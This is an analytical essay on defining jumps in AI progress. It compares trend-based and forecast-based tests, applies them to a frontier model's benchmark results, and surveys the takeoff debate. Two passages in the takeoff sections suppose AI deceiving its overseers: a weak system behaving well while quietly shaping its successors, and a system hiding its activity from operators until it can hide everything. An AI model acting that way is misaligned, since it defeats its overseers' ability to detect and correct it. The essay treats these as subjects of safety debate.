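The size of the Eiffel Tower's discontinuity depends on whether fallen buildings count, because many of the tallest medieval spires had fallen down. If only standing buildings count, the previous record was lower and had recently been rising by about 2.2 metres a year, so the tower's 300 metres came decades early. If fallen buildings count too, it came millennia early. AI Impacts considers only the smaller jump robust, because the all-time record had hardly moved for centuries and so gave no clear trend to compare the tower with.

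Every jump in the first four rows is at least ten years on both readings, although the second cable only just is. For extreme cases, the choice of curve therefore affects the size of the jump more than the verdict. It is more of a problem for smaller jumps, such as HMS *Warrior*'s. To test how much this matters, several researchers could each choose a curve from the records before the jump, without knowing what came next, and then compare their verdicts. If they nearly always agree, the observer's choice makes little practical difference, and defenders of the trend-based test are right to ignore it.

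That experiment would not settle the choice of metric. AI Impacts estimates that the nuclear bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, excluding development costs, while TNT cost about $10,400 per ton, both in 2014 dollars. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers the whole bomb and the second covers only the explosive. But anyone who cared mainly about the cost of destroying a target had no clear break to explain in 1945. The data can't determine which metric matters more, so people have to justify their choice by what they want to know.

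People also disagree about whose ignorance should count. The spreadsheet's third column is about major governments, which implies that theirs should. The American bomb did not surprise the US government, which had paid for it, but it did surprise governments that knew nothing of the project. Their ignorance matters if the question is whether one country could gain a sudden advantage. After DeepSeek's release, Amodei and the investors who sold Nvidia shares disagreed partly because he had been following training costs and many of them presumably had not.

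The right group depends on the decision the forecast is for, so more data can't settle the choice, but it can show whether the choice matters. If people with very different access to information give similar forecasts for the same result, it doesn't matter which group is used. If insiders' forecasts are far above everyone else's, calling a result discontinuous in the second sense means little without specifying the group. The forecasting tournaments that asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions measured part of this difference, but neither group consisted of people inside the leading AI companies who had seen unreleased models.

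The remaining disagreement is about the date of the forecast. If surprise matters because it leaves people unprepared, the date can depend on how long preparation takes. If a regulator needs two years to write rules and hire inspectors, the relevant forecast is from two years before the event, and an accurate forecast from a month before is no help. Someone who only wants to compare the two tests has no such guide but could use the date of the last record, so that both baselines cover the same period. For the Eiffel Tower, that means a forecast from 1884, and the result might depend on whether the forecaster wrote it before or after 18 September.

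## Both tests applied to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Over the next two months, researchers compared the model with several past trends. A panel of forecasters was also forecasting one of the same metrics when METR published the model's result. These data allow a rough numerical comparison of the two baselines.

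### How far the model was from past trends

Claude Mythos Preview was close to the trend on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI had not published a score for the model when Todd reviewed the evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but outsiders had used Anthropic's figures to estimate a score of about 161. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1 in April 2025. Adding 14 points a year to that gives almost 161 by the time of the Mythos announcement.

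The result is different on Anthropic's version of the index. Todd calculates that the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic put the model 5.8 points above a line through its earlier models. That line rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that a system carries out over many steps on its own. A reader replied that both estimates come from the same Anthropic data, so the mix of benchmarks probably doesn't explain the difference. A better explanation is that the lines describe different groups of models. Anthropic had been behind the leaders on Epoch's index, so a model could be far above Anthropic's line and still only reach the industry's.

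The departure is clearer in cybersecurity. On its cyber index, which uses about fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI found a seven-month lead (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) for the version that Glasswing participants received in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview that some evaluators tested was very close to GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found a break. It measures the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months in November 2025 and every 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". AISI does not say how many months ahead of the trends they were,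 and its tasks could hardly support an estimate, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also says it can't tell whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

METR's 50% time horizon has the same problem. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives METR's estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, reached about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, 16 hours is almost on trend, 55 hours is about seven months ahead, and 8.5 hours is below Opus 4.6. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also by METR, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

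Epoch AI also found that reports of serious software vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing brought up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives. The evidence for a jump is therefore strong for exploiting known weaknesses but much weaker for finding new ones.

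### What the panel expected

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about METR's 80% time horizon. This horizon is much shorter than the 50% one because the model has to succeed four times out of five. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the record at the start of the survey as 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR listed Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

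To find the deviation from trend, first count the doublings:

log₂(3.1 ÷ 1.5) = 1.05

Without counting Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that METR's 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, 1.05 doublings take 4.4 months. METR's listing came only 18 days (0.6 months) after the survey began, so the result was 3.8 months ahead of trend. The trend would have reached 3.1 hours around 1 September.

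The panel's forecast can be turned into a date in a similar way. Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours on 31 December takes 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one doubling every 7.1 months. If the horizon grew steadily at that rate, it would reach 3.1 hours around 2 December. The result came 6.8 months before that. Put into the identity for dates, these figures give

6.8 = 3.8 + 3.0

About four of the seven months are therefore deviation from trend, and the other three come from a panel that expected less than the trend. The same calculation for all three groups gives:

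| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | When the median path reaches 3.1 hours | Months early | Deviation from trend | Gap between forecast and trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | Early December 2026 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | Late November 2026 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Public | 3.0 hours | Mid-January 2027 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Anyone could have calculated the gap between forecast and trend before METR published its result. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would be 6 hours at the end of 2026, far above all three medians. The gap was much wider for later years. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, but on the trend it would reach eight hours around February 2027.

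*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year but predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computing. That argument could justify a forecast below the trend, but the published medians don't show how many panellists had it in mind.

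These medians also don't show whether the result passes the expectation-based test as the invented example set it up. That would require the panel's probability of a horizon of 3.1 hours by 8 May, but the question was about the end of the year. The experts' median for that date is slightly above 3.1 hours, so the surprise so far is how early the result came. If the record continues to rise, the year-end level will also be a surprise. At one doubling every 4.2 months from 8 May, the record would be about 11 hours at the end of December.

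### The choice of doubling time

METR's original estimate, from data going back to 2019, was that time horizons double about every seven months. If that is the trend, 1.05 doublings are 7.3 months of progress, and the calculation becomes

6.8 = 6.7 + 0.1

Almost all of the surprise is now deviation from trend. The experts' median nearly matches an extension of the old seven-month trend, so the panel resembles the extrapolators in the invented example. If we instead use METR's estimate of an 89-day doubling time since 2024, the deviation is only 2.5 months and the gap is 4.4 months.

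The total is 6.8 months whichever rate is used, because it depends only on the panel and the date of the result. The rate changes how much of that total is attributed to AI and how much to the forecasters. The 4.2-month rate suits the comparison best because it describes the 80% horizon and excludes the model under test. METR's 89 days and seven months both describe the 50% horizon, although METR says the two horizons follow very similar trends. The 89-day estimate is probably a little too fast, because METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less.

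Using the doubling time also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. This makes it much easier for a model to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If some of the growth since late 2024 happened in that range, those doublings were easier than the one from 1.5 to 3.1 hours, and the lead of 3.8 months understates the jump.

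### Dates, versions and error bars

The 18 days in the calculation are the time between the opening of a survey and the update of a web page. METR tested Mythos Preview in March and listed it in May, and whichever model held the previous record was also released before 20 April. AI trend lines usually use release dates. If the previous record holder was released two months before Mythos Preview, the deviation would be 4.4 − 2.0 = 2.4 months instead of 3.8.

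METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview and measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, well ahead of the panel's path but lower than two forecasters had predicted. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting estimates time horizons from scores on Anthropic's index. This method had led abstatisticalconsulting to predict 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and Todd to predict about 6. abstatisticalconsulting thinks the result was lower because METR tested an early version, and now predicts 4.6 hours for the version that Anthropic launched. If that is right, the model had passed the experts' year-end median before the survey opened, but METR would need to test the launch version to confirm it.

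Predictions of the 50% horizon varied widely between forecasters. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, estimated about 16 hours using a regression on 14 earlier reasoning models. abstatisticalconsulting had estimated about 40 hours. METR's result of "at least 16" is compatible with both, so we can't tell from it which forecaster was surprised.

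Measurement error could reduce the total surprise. If the earlier record is correct but the true horizon of Mythos Preview is about 2.5 hours, 20% below METR's value, the result is 4.6 months early, of which 2.5 are deviation from trend and 2.1 are the gap. An error of this size is plausible, since METR reports that its results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models solve more of its tasks.

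It is harder to establish what the panellists knew. Mythos Preview and Anthropic's benchmark scores had been public for 13 days when the survey opened, so panellists could have guessed that METR's next record was near. METR had already tested the model and may have had early figures. Anyone who answered between 8 and 11 May could have looked up the result. Answers based on it would raise the medians and make the surprise look smaller than it was. The institute's summary doesn't separate early answers from late ones.

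Share and bond prices add little here. Andrews and Farboodi studied only earlier model releases, and anyone running an event study on Mythos Preview would have to choose among the announcement on 7 April, METR's listing on 8 May, and the AISI and Epoch reports that followed.

### What the trend looked like by November

In the spring, Mythos Preview looked like it might be a one-time jump. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 soon afterwards, and it was only about one point above the company's previous trend line. Todd thought the most likely explanations for Mythos Preview were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat.

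METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made a single step at Mythos Preview less likely. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and saw unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes the main estimate that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to AI doing research work. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue for one step at Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate otherwise, but the internal models rule that out.

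This changes the trend-based verdict on Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's old trend line of 13.6 points a year became 1.9 times as steep in October 2025, the steeper line would be about six points above the old one by 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old line. It looked five months ahead of the trend in April but close to it by November, though METR's estimate uses data that include Mythos Preview, so some of this agreement is automatic. The experts' forecast has not changed since May, and the result still beats it by 6.8 months.

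Outsiders can check only part of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping other developers. The industry-wide index shows no similar bend, and Epoch AI still fits a single straight line to the best models from September 2024 to September 2026. So far the acceleration has been found only in one company's models, some of them unreleased.

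The next jump may be even harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The panel's question about the 80% horizon stays open until the end of December, and the answer will depend on which models METR can still test.

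## What continuity and foom proponents each mean by a jump

Each verdict on Claude Mythos Preview depends on a stated metric, a curve or a panel, so readers can recheck it. The takeoff debate is older than METR's time horizons and the forecasting tournaments, and its participants use other measures. Some compare new AI systems with past progress. Others look at the growth of the world economy, the calendar time between two levels of ability, or the gap between one project and all the others. Two people can therefore picture the same future and disagree only about whether to call it a jump.

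### Progress compared with its own past

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, defined a continuous takeoff by inverting AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity. In a continuous takeoff, powerful AI develops "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress", and no single project pulls ahead with a system far more competent than any before it. As in AI Impacts' definition, the expectation comes from extrapolating past progress, so it doesn't require anyone to have made a prediction.

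Barnett's example is GANs, programs that learn to generate images. They produced crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. He counts this as continuous because each paper improved a little on the last one and used more computing power, even though someone who hadn't followed the field for those four years would have been astonished. He also doesn't think a large imbalance of power proves that there was a jump. Rifles became slightly more accurate each decade, yet the nations that could make them had a great advantage over those that couldn't.

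Barnett cares about continuity because of safety. If each AI system is only slightly stronger than earlier ones, people can shut down the ones that misbehave and correct the next, and a failure looks like a bad product launch. If one system leaps far ahead, its designers have to get its goals right the first time. A reader objected that a system too weak to win a conflict with its owners has no reason to start one, and could instead behave well, wait, and quietly influence the design of its successors. Barnett replied that some systems would probably try too early and fail, which would teach people what to fix. That is plausible, but a smooth trend in capabilities doesn't establish that AI systems would behave this way.

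Barnett later conceded a problem with the definition itself, which is that extrapolation depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases that one chooses to extend. Hanson sees economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the one before. Someone in 1800 who extended the previous century's progress would have missed the Industrial Revolution, but world output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a single hyperbola with no break. Yudkowsky, on the foom side, has also complained about this freedom to choose. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again*, he calls the exchange of rival analogies "reference class tennis", because the number of analogies is unlimited and everyone has a different one.

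### Two doublings of world output

In a February 2018 essay quoted by AI Impacts, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, this does not happen. World output is the total value of the goods and services that people produce, and Christiano uses it as a barometer for other effects of AI, including military ones.

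The yearly growth rate that doubles output in T years is

growth rate = 2^(1/T) − 1

Doubling output in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, compared with about 19% for four years, 41% for two and 100% for one. Christiano puts current growth at about 3%. In a slow takeoff, the world therefore spends several years growing much faster than now before growth reaches 100% a year. The table shows three invented paths, each with output doubling in the fifth year.

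| Growth in the four years before | Total growth over those years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 140% | Slow |
| 5%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 70% | Fast |
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 22% | Fast |

On the middle path growth does pass through 40%, but too briefly for output to double.

This test doesn't use a trend. If world output doubles in a year, it ends up about 22 years ahead of a steady 3% trend, whatever happened in the preceding four years. With a threshold of ten years, all three paths would therefore count as discontinuous under the trend-based test, including the one that Christiano calls slow. He describes AI as another, faster step in hyperbolic growth that is already under way. A slow takeoff could continue that hyperbolic curve, but he would then have to defend the curve as well as the test.

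The test doesn't involve a forecast either, so a fast takeoff would still count as fast if everyone had predicted it. Nobody can apply the test until very late, after output has doubled within a year.

A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how the test can diverge from the trend in AI itself. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Let human output stay at 1 while AI output grows by a factor r every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output reaches a level a such that

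1 + r × a = 2 × (1 + a), which gives a = 1 ÷ (r − 2)

Suppose human output is constant at 1. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output is also 1. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81, so world output has grown from 1.01 to 2, almost exactly a doubling, and a little human growth would complete it. If AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 every year, world output nearly triples in the four years before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, world output grows by only 50% in those four years, and the takeoff is fast. But AI output that quadruples every year stays on the same exponential trend, so it contains no jump by the trend-based test.

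World output may also be the wrong measure to watch. Some writers argue that AI could make a catastrophe unavoidable before output speeds up, in which case the four-year doubling might come too late to serve as a warning, or never come. Christiano has since described the disagreement in terms of AI's annual revenue before growth becomes explosive, which can at least be checked year by year. On the slow view, general AI systems bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, while on the fast view they bring in less, perhaps far less.

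### Time on the clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs in his book *Superintelligence* by how long a system takes to go from roughly matching a human adult to far exceeding the combined intellect of humanity. AI Impacts lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). His categories don't cover takeoffs that last a few weeks.

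Neither moment is easy to date, because AI surpasses people at some tasks long before others. Tobias Baumann, another writer on takeoff, therefore proposed tracking the share of the world's economic activity that comes from autonomous AI. He also suggested that time could be measured as economic or political time instead of calendar time, so that a year counts for more when the economy or society is changing quickly.

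The duration of a takeoff doesn't determine whether progress departs from its trend. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years while staying on trend, and a takeoff of that length is moderate on Bostrom's scale. A slow takeoff could include a large jump if a single advance put AI twenty years ahead of trend and then left it there for decades. Duration also doesn't depend on what anyone forecast, although Bostrom is interested in it because it affects how well people can prepare. Governments could respond during a takeoff that lasts decades, but not during one that lasts hours.

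### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky have been arguing mainly about whether progress would be concentrated in one project. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* includes a thought experiment in which a venture capitalist considers UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over the world. Hanson thought investors would be right to doubt this plan, and that foom was much the same plan carried out with an AI.

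In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017) he spells out what he takes foom to be:

1. A small team has an AI system, and both are tiny on a global scale.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, or the system grows past some natural threshold, and its performance rises greatly.
3. The improved system helps the team to find several more innovations quickly, while other AI teams improve much less.
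4. The system becomes better than the whole rest of the world at some key task, such as innovating or stealing resources.
5. It gathers resources until it is in effect more powerful than everyone else combined, all within hours to months.

According to Hanson, someone who believes in foom must believe that an initially small team can outgrow everyone else combined. Believing in very smart machines, in their arriving soon, or in much faster world growth is not enough. He asks how a small team could do this, given that the rest of the world is already trying hard to innovate and would benefit from the same feedback between better software and faster research. He compares foom to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" by himself and waving it about in the town square. He also sees a mind as a collection of thousands of useful modules, so there is no single place to improve it.

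Robin Hanson uses the term *lumpiness* for whether progress comes in large chunks or in a slower, steadier stream. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, his evidence is that no academic field has its citations concentrated in a few papers, and that most innovation consists of many small things with an occasional larger one. He concludes that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. That warning is a consequence of his view, not part of the definition of lumpiness. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he describes recent machine learning systems as fairly close to one another in ability and gradually improving.

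Concentration depends on how a project compares with its rivals on the same date, whereas the trend-based test compares a result with earlier ones. If every developer in the mathematics example had reached 290 in the same month, the result would have been 12 years ahead of trend without giving anyone a lead. Conversely, a company that improves slightly faster than its rivals for twenty years can become dominant without any jump.

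Hanson also doesn't expect a slow transition in the ordinary sense. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. If the growth rate climbed by a steady percentage each year during that decade until output doubled every three months, world output would roughly triple in the four years before the first year in which it doubled. By Christiano's test, this takeoff would be slow, and it would be fast only if the transition took less than about six years.

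### What a threshold does

In September 2021, Yudkowsky replied line by line to Christiano's essay, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript with the discussion that followed. Christiano had described the fast view as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said this was not his position. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so there is never a year of 3,000% growth. He thinks regulations and slow adoption tend to keep world output on trend. For example, a system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because design no longer takes up most of the time. He expects the AI that finally breaks the trend to do so without waiting for permission.

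He accepts that precursors will exist, and writes that some step in the process is always "continuous on some level". An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, there was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost did. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. But he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He says nobody ran a company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon that now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

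The most precise version of his argument concerns neutrons. In a reactor, the multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each present neutron gives rise to:

neutrons after n generations = starting number × kⁿ

After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons fall to about 45 if the multiplication factor k is 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if k is 1.001. The two values of k differ by 0.2%, and the neutron count follows a smooth exponential in both cases.

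For an AI that improves itself, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. With k at 0.999, one improvement leads to about 1,000 in total before the process dies out. With k above 1, the process has no such limit. Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" could mean five years or five days. Going from 0.999 to 1.001 takes two years if k rises by 0.001 a year, but about a week if it rises by 0.1 a year. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly k will rise, which neither the principle that precursors exist nor the reactor analogy determines.

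Crossing the threshold of k = 1 isn't enough for an explosion. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons takes about 690 generations to double. Those generations pass quickly in a reactor, but if each round of AI improvement took a week, the same factor would give a doubling every 13 years. An abrupt takeoff needs short rounds, or a k that climbs well past 1 soon after reaching it. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and far-reaching enough to dominate the world, so people who expect one to do so need a specific reason. It would take the argument more seriously if someone modelled the loop with measured quantities and the model showed very fast growth.

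This also fits AI Impacts' earlier remark that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity but would look much like one to us. The resemblance depends on how quickly people can observe and react. A count that doubles every second looks like a jump to someone who checks it once a minute, even if she forecast the curve perfectly, and she would still have no time to act.

An AI's incentives can also create thresholds. Yudkowsky imagines a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. A slightly better system can hide everything, so it no longer holds back. This small gain in ability changes the behaviour completely, so a smooth trend in the ability to deceive would give little warning.

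Both sides appeal to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky answers that designs in which a small change produces very general ability must exist, since evolution found them. AI Impacts leans towards Christiano and doubts that individual intelligence explains the gap, since humans may owe much of their success to language and to sharing innovations in groups.

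Yudkowsky faces a harder objection from AI Impacts' discussion of technologies that "start high", meaning that they score well on some new metric as soon as they exist. AI Impacts argues that if the new trait mattered, it would also move some broader, older metric, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, so a real threshold should still show up as a departure from a past trend. Yudkowsky's scenario meets this condition, but only at the very end, when the departure and the catastrophe happen together.

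People disagree about how much the foom side's case depends on a jump. The argument resumed over a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence. Asterisk's critical review, *More Was Possible*, calls foom probably the most controversial premise among people who worry about superintelligence, and essential to the book's argument that such an AI would want to kill everyone. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the book's scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much, and that catastrophe remains the most likely outcome even if progress is relatively slow. If so, someone could reject every kind of jump described in this section and still share Yudkowsky's conclusion.

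### Attempts to repair the vocabulary

The word "slow" has drawn complaints from both sides. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon argues on LessWrong that newcomers take it to mean a takeoff that needs more calendar time. He weakly expects a smooth takeoff to need less, since AI would help build better AI from early on. He proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One reader replied that "fast" already makes sense as a description of the curve's slope, which somewhat supports Raemon's point that the terms are confusing. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson also considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer for his three-year model.

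Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky calls this disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect that impact to come later, counting from the present, and sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Christiano's claim is true if one holds the difficulty of building superintelligence fixed, but it is misleading as a comparison of the two camps' predictions.

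One critic of the term "continuous" would replace it with "historical" and "ahistorical" progress, because mathematical continuity doesn't make a curve predictable. An S-shaped curve is continuous but very hard to extrapolate before it bends, while a staircase with equal steps is discontinuous but easy to predict after a few steps. For this critic, the real question is how far future AI progress will resemble past progress. The new labels make the trend-based test explicit, but Barnett's difficulty remains, since people still have to choose which history to compare with. The result also depends on how they extend the trend. Every step of the staircase departs from a straight line drawn through it, but none departs from the pattern of steps.

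Other writers have kept the old words but separated their meanings. One proposal distinguishes whether progress breaks sharply from the previous curve, how steep the curve is, and how many years pass before AGI. A sudden break might act as a fire alarm, though perhaps too late. If progress is continuous, gradual and spread over many years, people could get used to each change and never notice the danger, so continuity may not bring the warning it is commonly assumed to bring.

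A break can also be in the level of ability or in its rate of growth. Bostrom's own sketch of a takeoff has two kinks, one where the system reaches human ability and one where it begins to do most of the work of improving itself. Ability doesn't jump at either point, so a test for jumps in level would miss both, while a test for changes in slope, such as Anthropic's, is meant to find them.

### Trend, forecast or neither

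The table classifies each definition by what someone would need in order to apply it.

| Definition | What decides the matter | Past trend | Recorded forecast | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' discontinuity | Years of past progress in one advance | Needed | Not needed | Trend-based |
| Barnett's continuous takeoff | Fit with extrapolated progress | Needed | Not needed | Trend-based |
| Historical or ahistorical progress | Resemblance to past progress | Needed | Not needed | Trend-based |
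| Christiano's slow takeoff | Order of two doublings of world output | Not needed | Not needed | Neither |
| Bostrom's durations | Time between two levels of ability | Not needed | Not needed | Neither |
| Hanson's local explosion | One project against the rest of the world | Not needed | Not needed | Neither |
| Yudkowsky's threshold | Effect of a small change in the system | Not needed | Not needed | Neither |
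| Vinge's singularity | Failure of present models of the future | Not needed | Needed in some form | Closest to expectation-based |

Hanson's lumpiness is a borderline case. Calling an innovation a large chunk requires some idea of the usual size. A past trend could supply that, but Hanson gets it by comparing innovations across many fields.

Only Vinge's idea depends on what people can foresee. Barnett treats it as essentially the opposite of a continuous takeoff, although people's current models could fail even if every metric stayed on trend. To test for a jump in Vinge's sense, someone would have to decide whose models count and collect their predictions in advance. Surprise matters because it leaves people unprepared, but they might not prepare even for a change they foresaw. Yudkowsky has argued that people may see a danger coming and still fail to act, because nobody wants to be the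 first to look alarmed.

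## Which test the takeoff debate uses as evidence

People who argue about takeoff often define a jump by one test and use a different one when they cite past events as evidence. The clearest case is the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, who spent much of it discussing what recent advances had shown and how either man could earn credit for predicting the next ones.

### Three disputed advances

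Yudkowsky argued that AI progress had surprised people who thought as Hanson did. He wrote that the sort of person who finds Christiano's essay convincing is the sort who believed Hanson in 2008, and that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 then caught such people "flatfooted". AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and Yudkowsky said it shocked researchers in that field even after the first AlphaFold had shocked them. His argument depends on what people believed before each result, so it would work just as well if all three results lay on a smooth curve.

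Yudkowsky also argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in how well programs played Go, even though it contained little new technology. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the break. He proposed measuring progress by how fast the best program's Elo rating rises per year, or per unit of research spending, and expected progress in Go to look "completely fine" on such measures. He thought a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory takes over a record that a single programmer used to set, and that it amounts to a few years of progress. He called his expectation closer to a prediction than to an explanation after the fact, because he didn't know the history in much detail, but he thought he knew enough of it that he shouldn't get much credit.

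The choice between years and spending can decide the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Go programs gain 50 points a year while lone programmers write them, and that each doubling of spending adds 100 points:

gain in rating = 100 × log₂(new spending ÷ old spending)

A laboratory that spends 64 times as much gains 600 points at once, because 64 is six doublings. Its result is 12 years ahead of the yearly trend, which exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it is exactly on the spending trend.

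Yudkowsky expected Christiano to argue that, even if the spending curve was smooth, nobody could repeat AlphaGo with AGI because by then everyone would already be spending as much as they could. Christiano agreed that this was his prediction. He estimated that AI research spending was roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

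Yudkowsky answered that a field can look crowded while no one is working on the important part of it. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with that much computing power was building anything like it. A smooth curve of rating against spending is therefore little help to someone who can't predict where the money will go.

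Neither man offered a series of past scores for AlphaFold 2. Christiano guessed that its value was fairly small and compared it with the cost. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case chosen because it worked.

The argument over GPT-3 took place mostly in the comments on the transcript. Barnett plotted language models' scores for predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the curve, which he didn't find very impressive. The writer Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with that score. He said people were shocked because the trend continued and brought new abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples. He asked who in 2018 had predicted those abilities for a model of that size. Barnett knew of nobody,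 but said that the lack of a forecast counts against a theory only if its supporters were making forecasts.

Christiano also thought the surprise was legitimate. In his account, pessimists had wrongly expected the scaling trend to break, and GPT-3 showed that it would continue. Like the count of 160 in the invented example, GPT-3 was close to its trend and still surprised many people. It is good evidence against those who doubted the trend, but the continuity view gives no reason to expect the trend to break.

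The new abilities are harder for Christiano's side to explain. The commenter Edouard Harris pointed out that some of them, such as arithmetic, are easy to measure. He suggested that performance rises along an S-shaped curve as models grow, while developers enlarge their models in big steps. A single step could then raise performance from almost nothing to halfway up the curve. Performance would improve smoothly with model size, but people would see a jump between one release and the next.

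### Smooth curves in hindsight

Christiano offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky replied in part that AlphaGo had seemed to surprise supporters of Hanson's view, judging by what they had said beforehand. He added that people can always find an abstraction afterwards in which progress was smooth, and that there will be one "when the world ends too". He considered this very important in practice, because it means that smoothness in hindsight doesn't make the future predictable.

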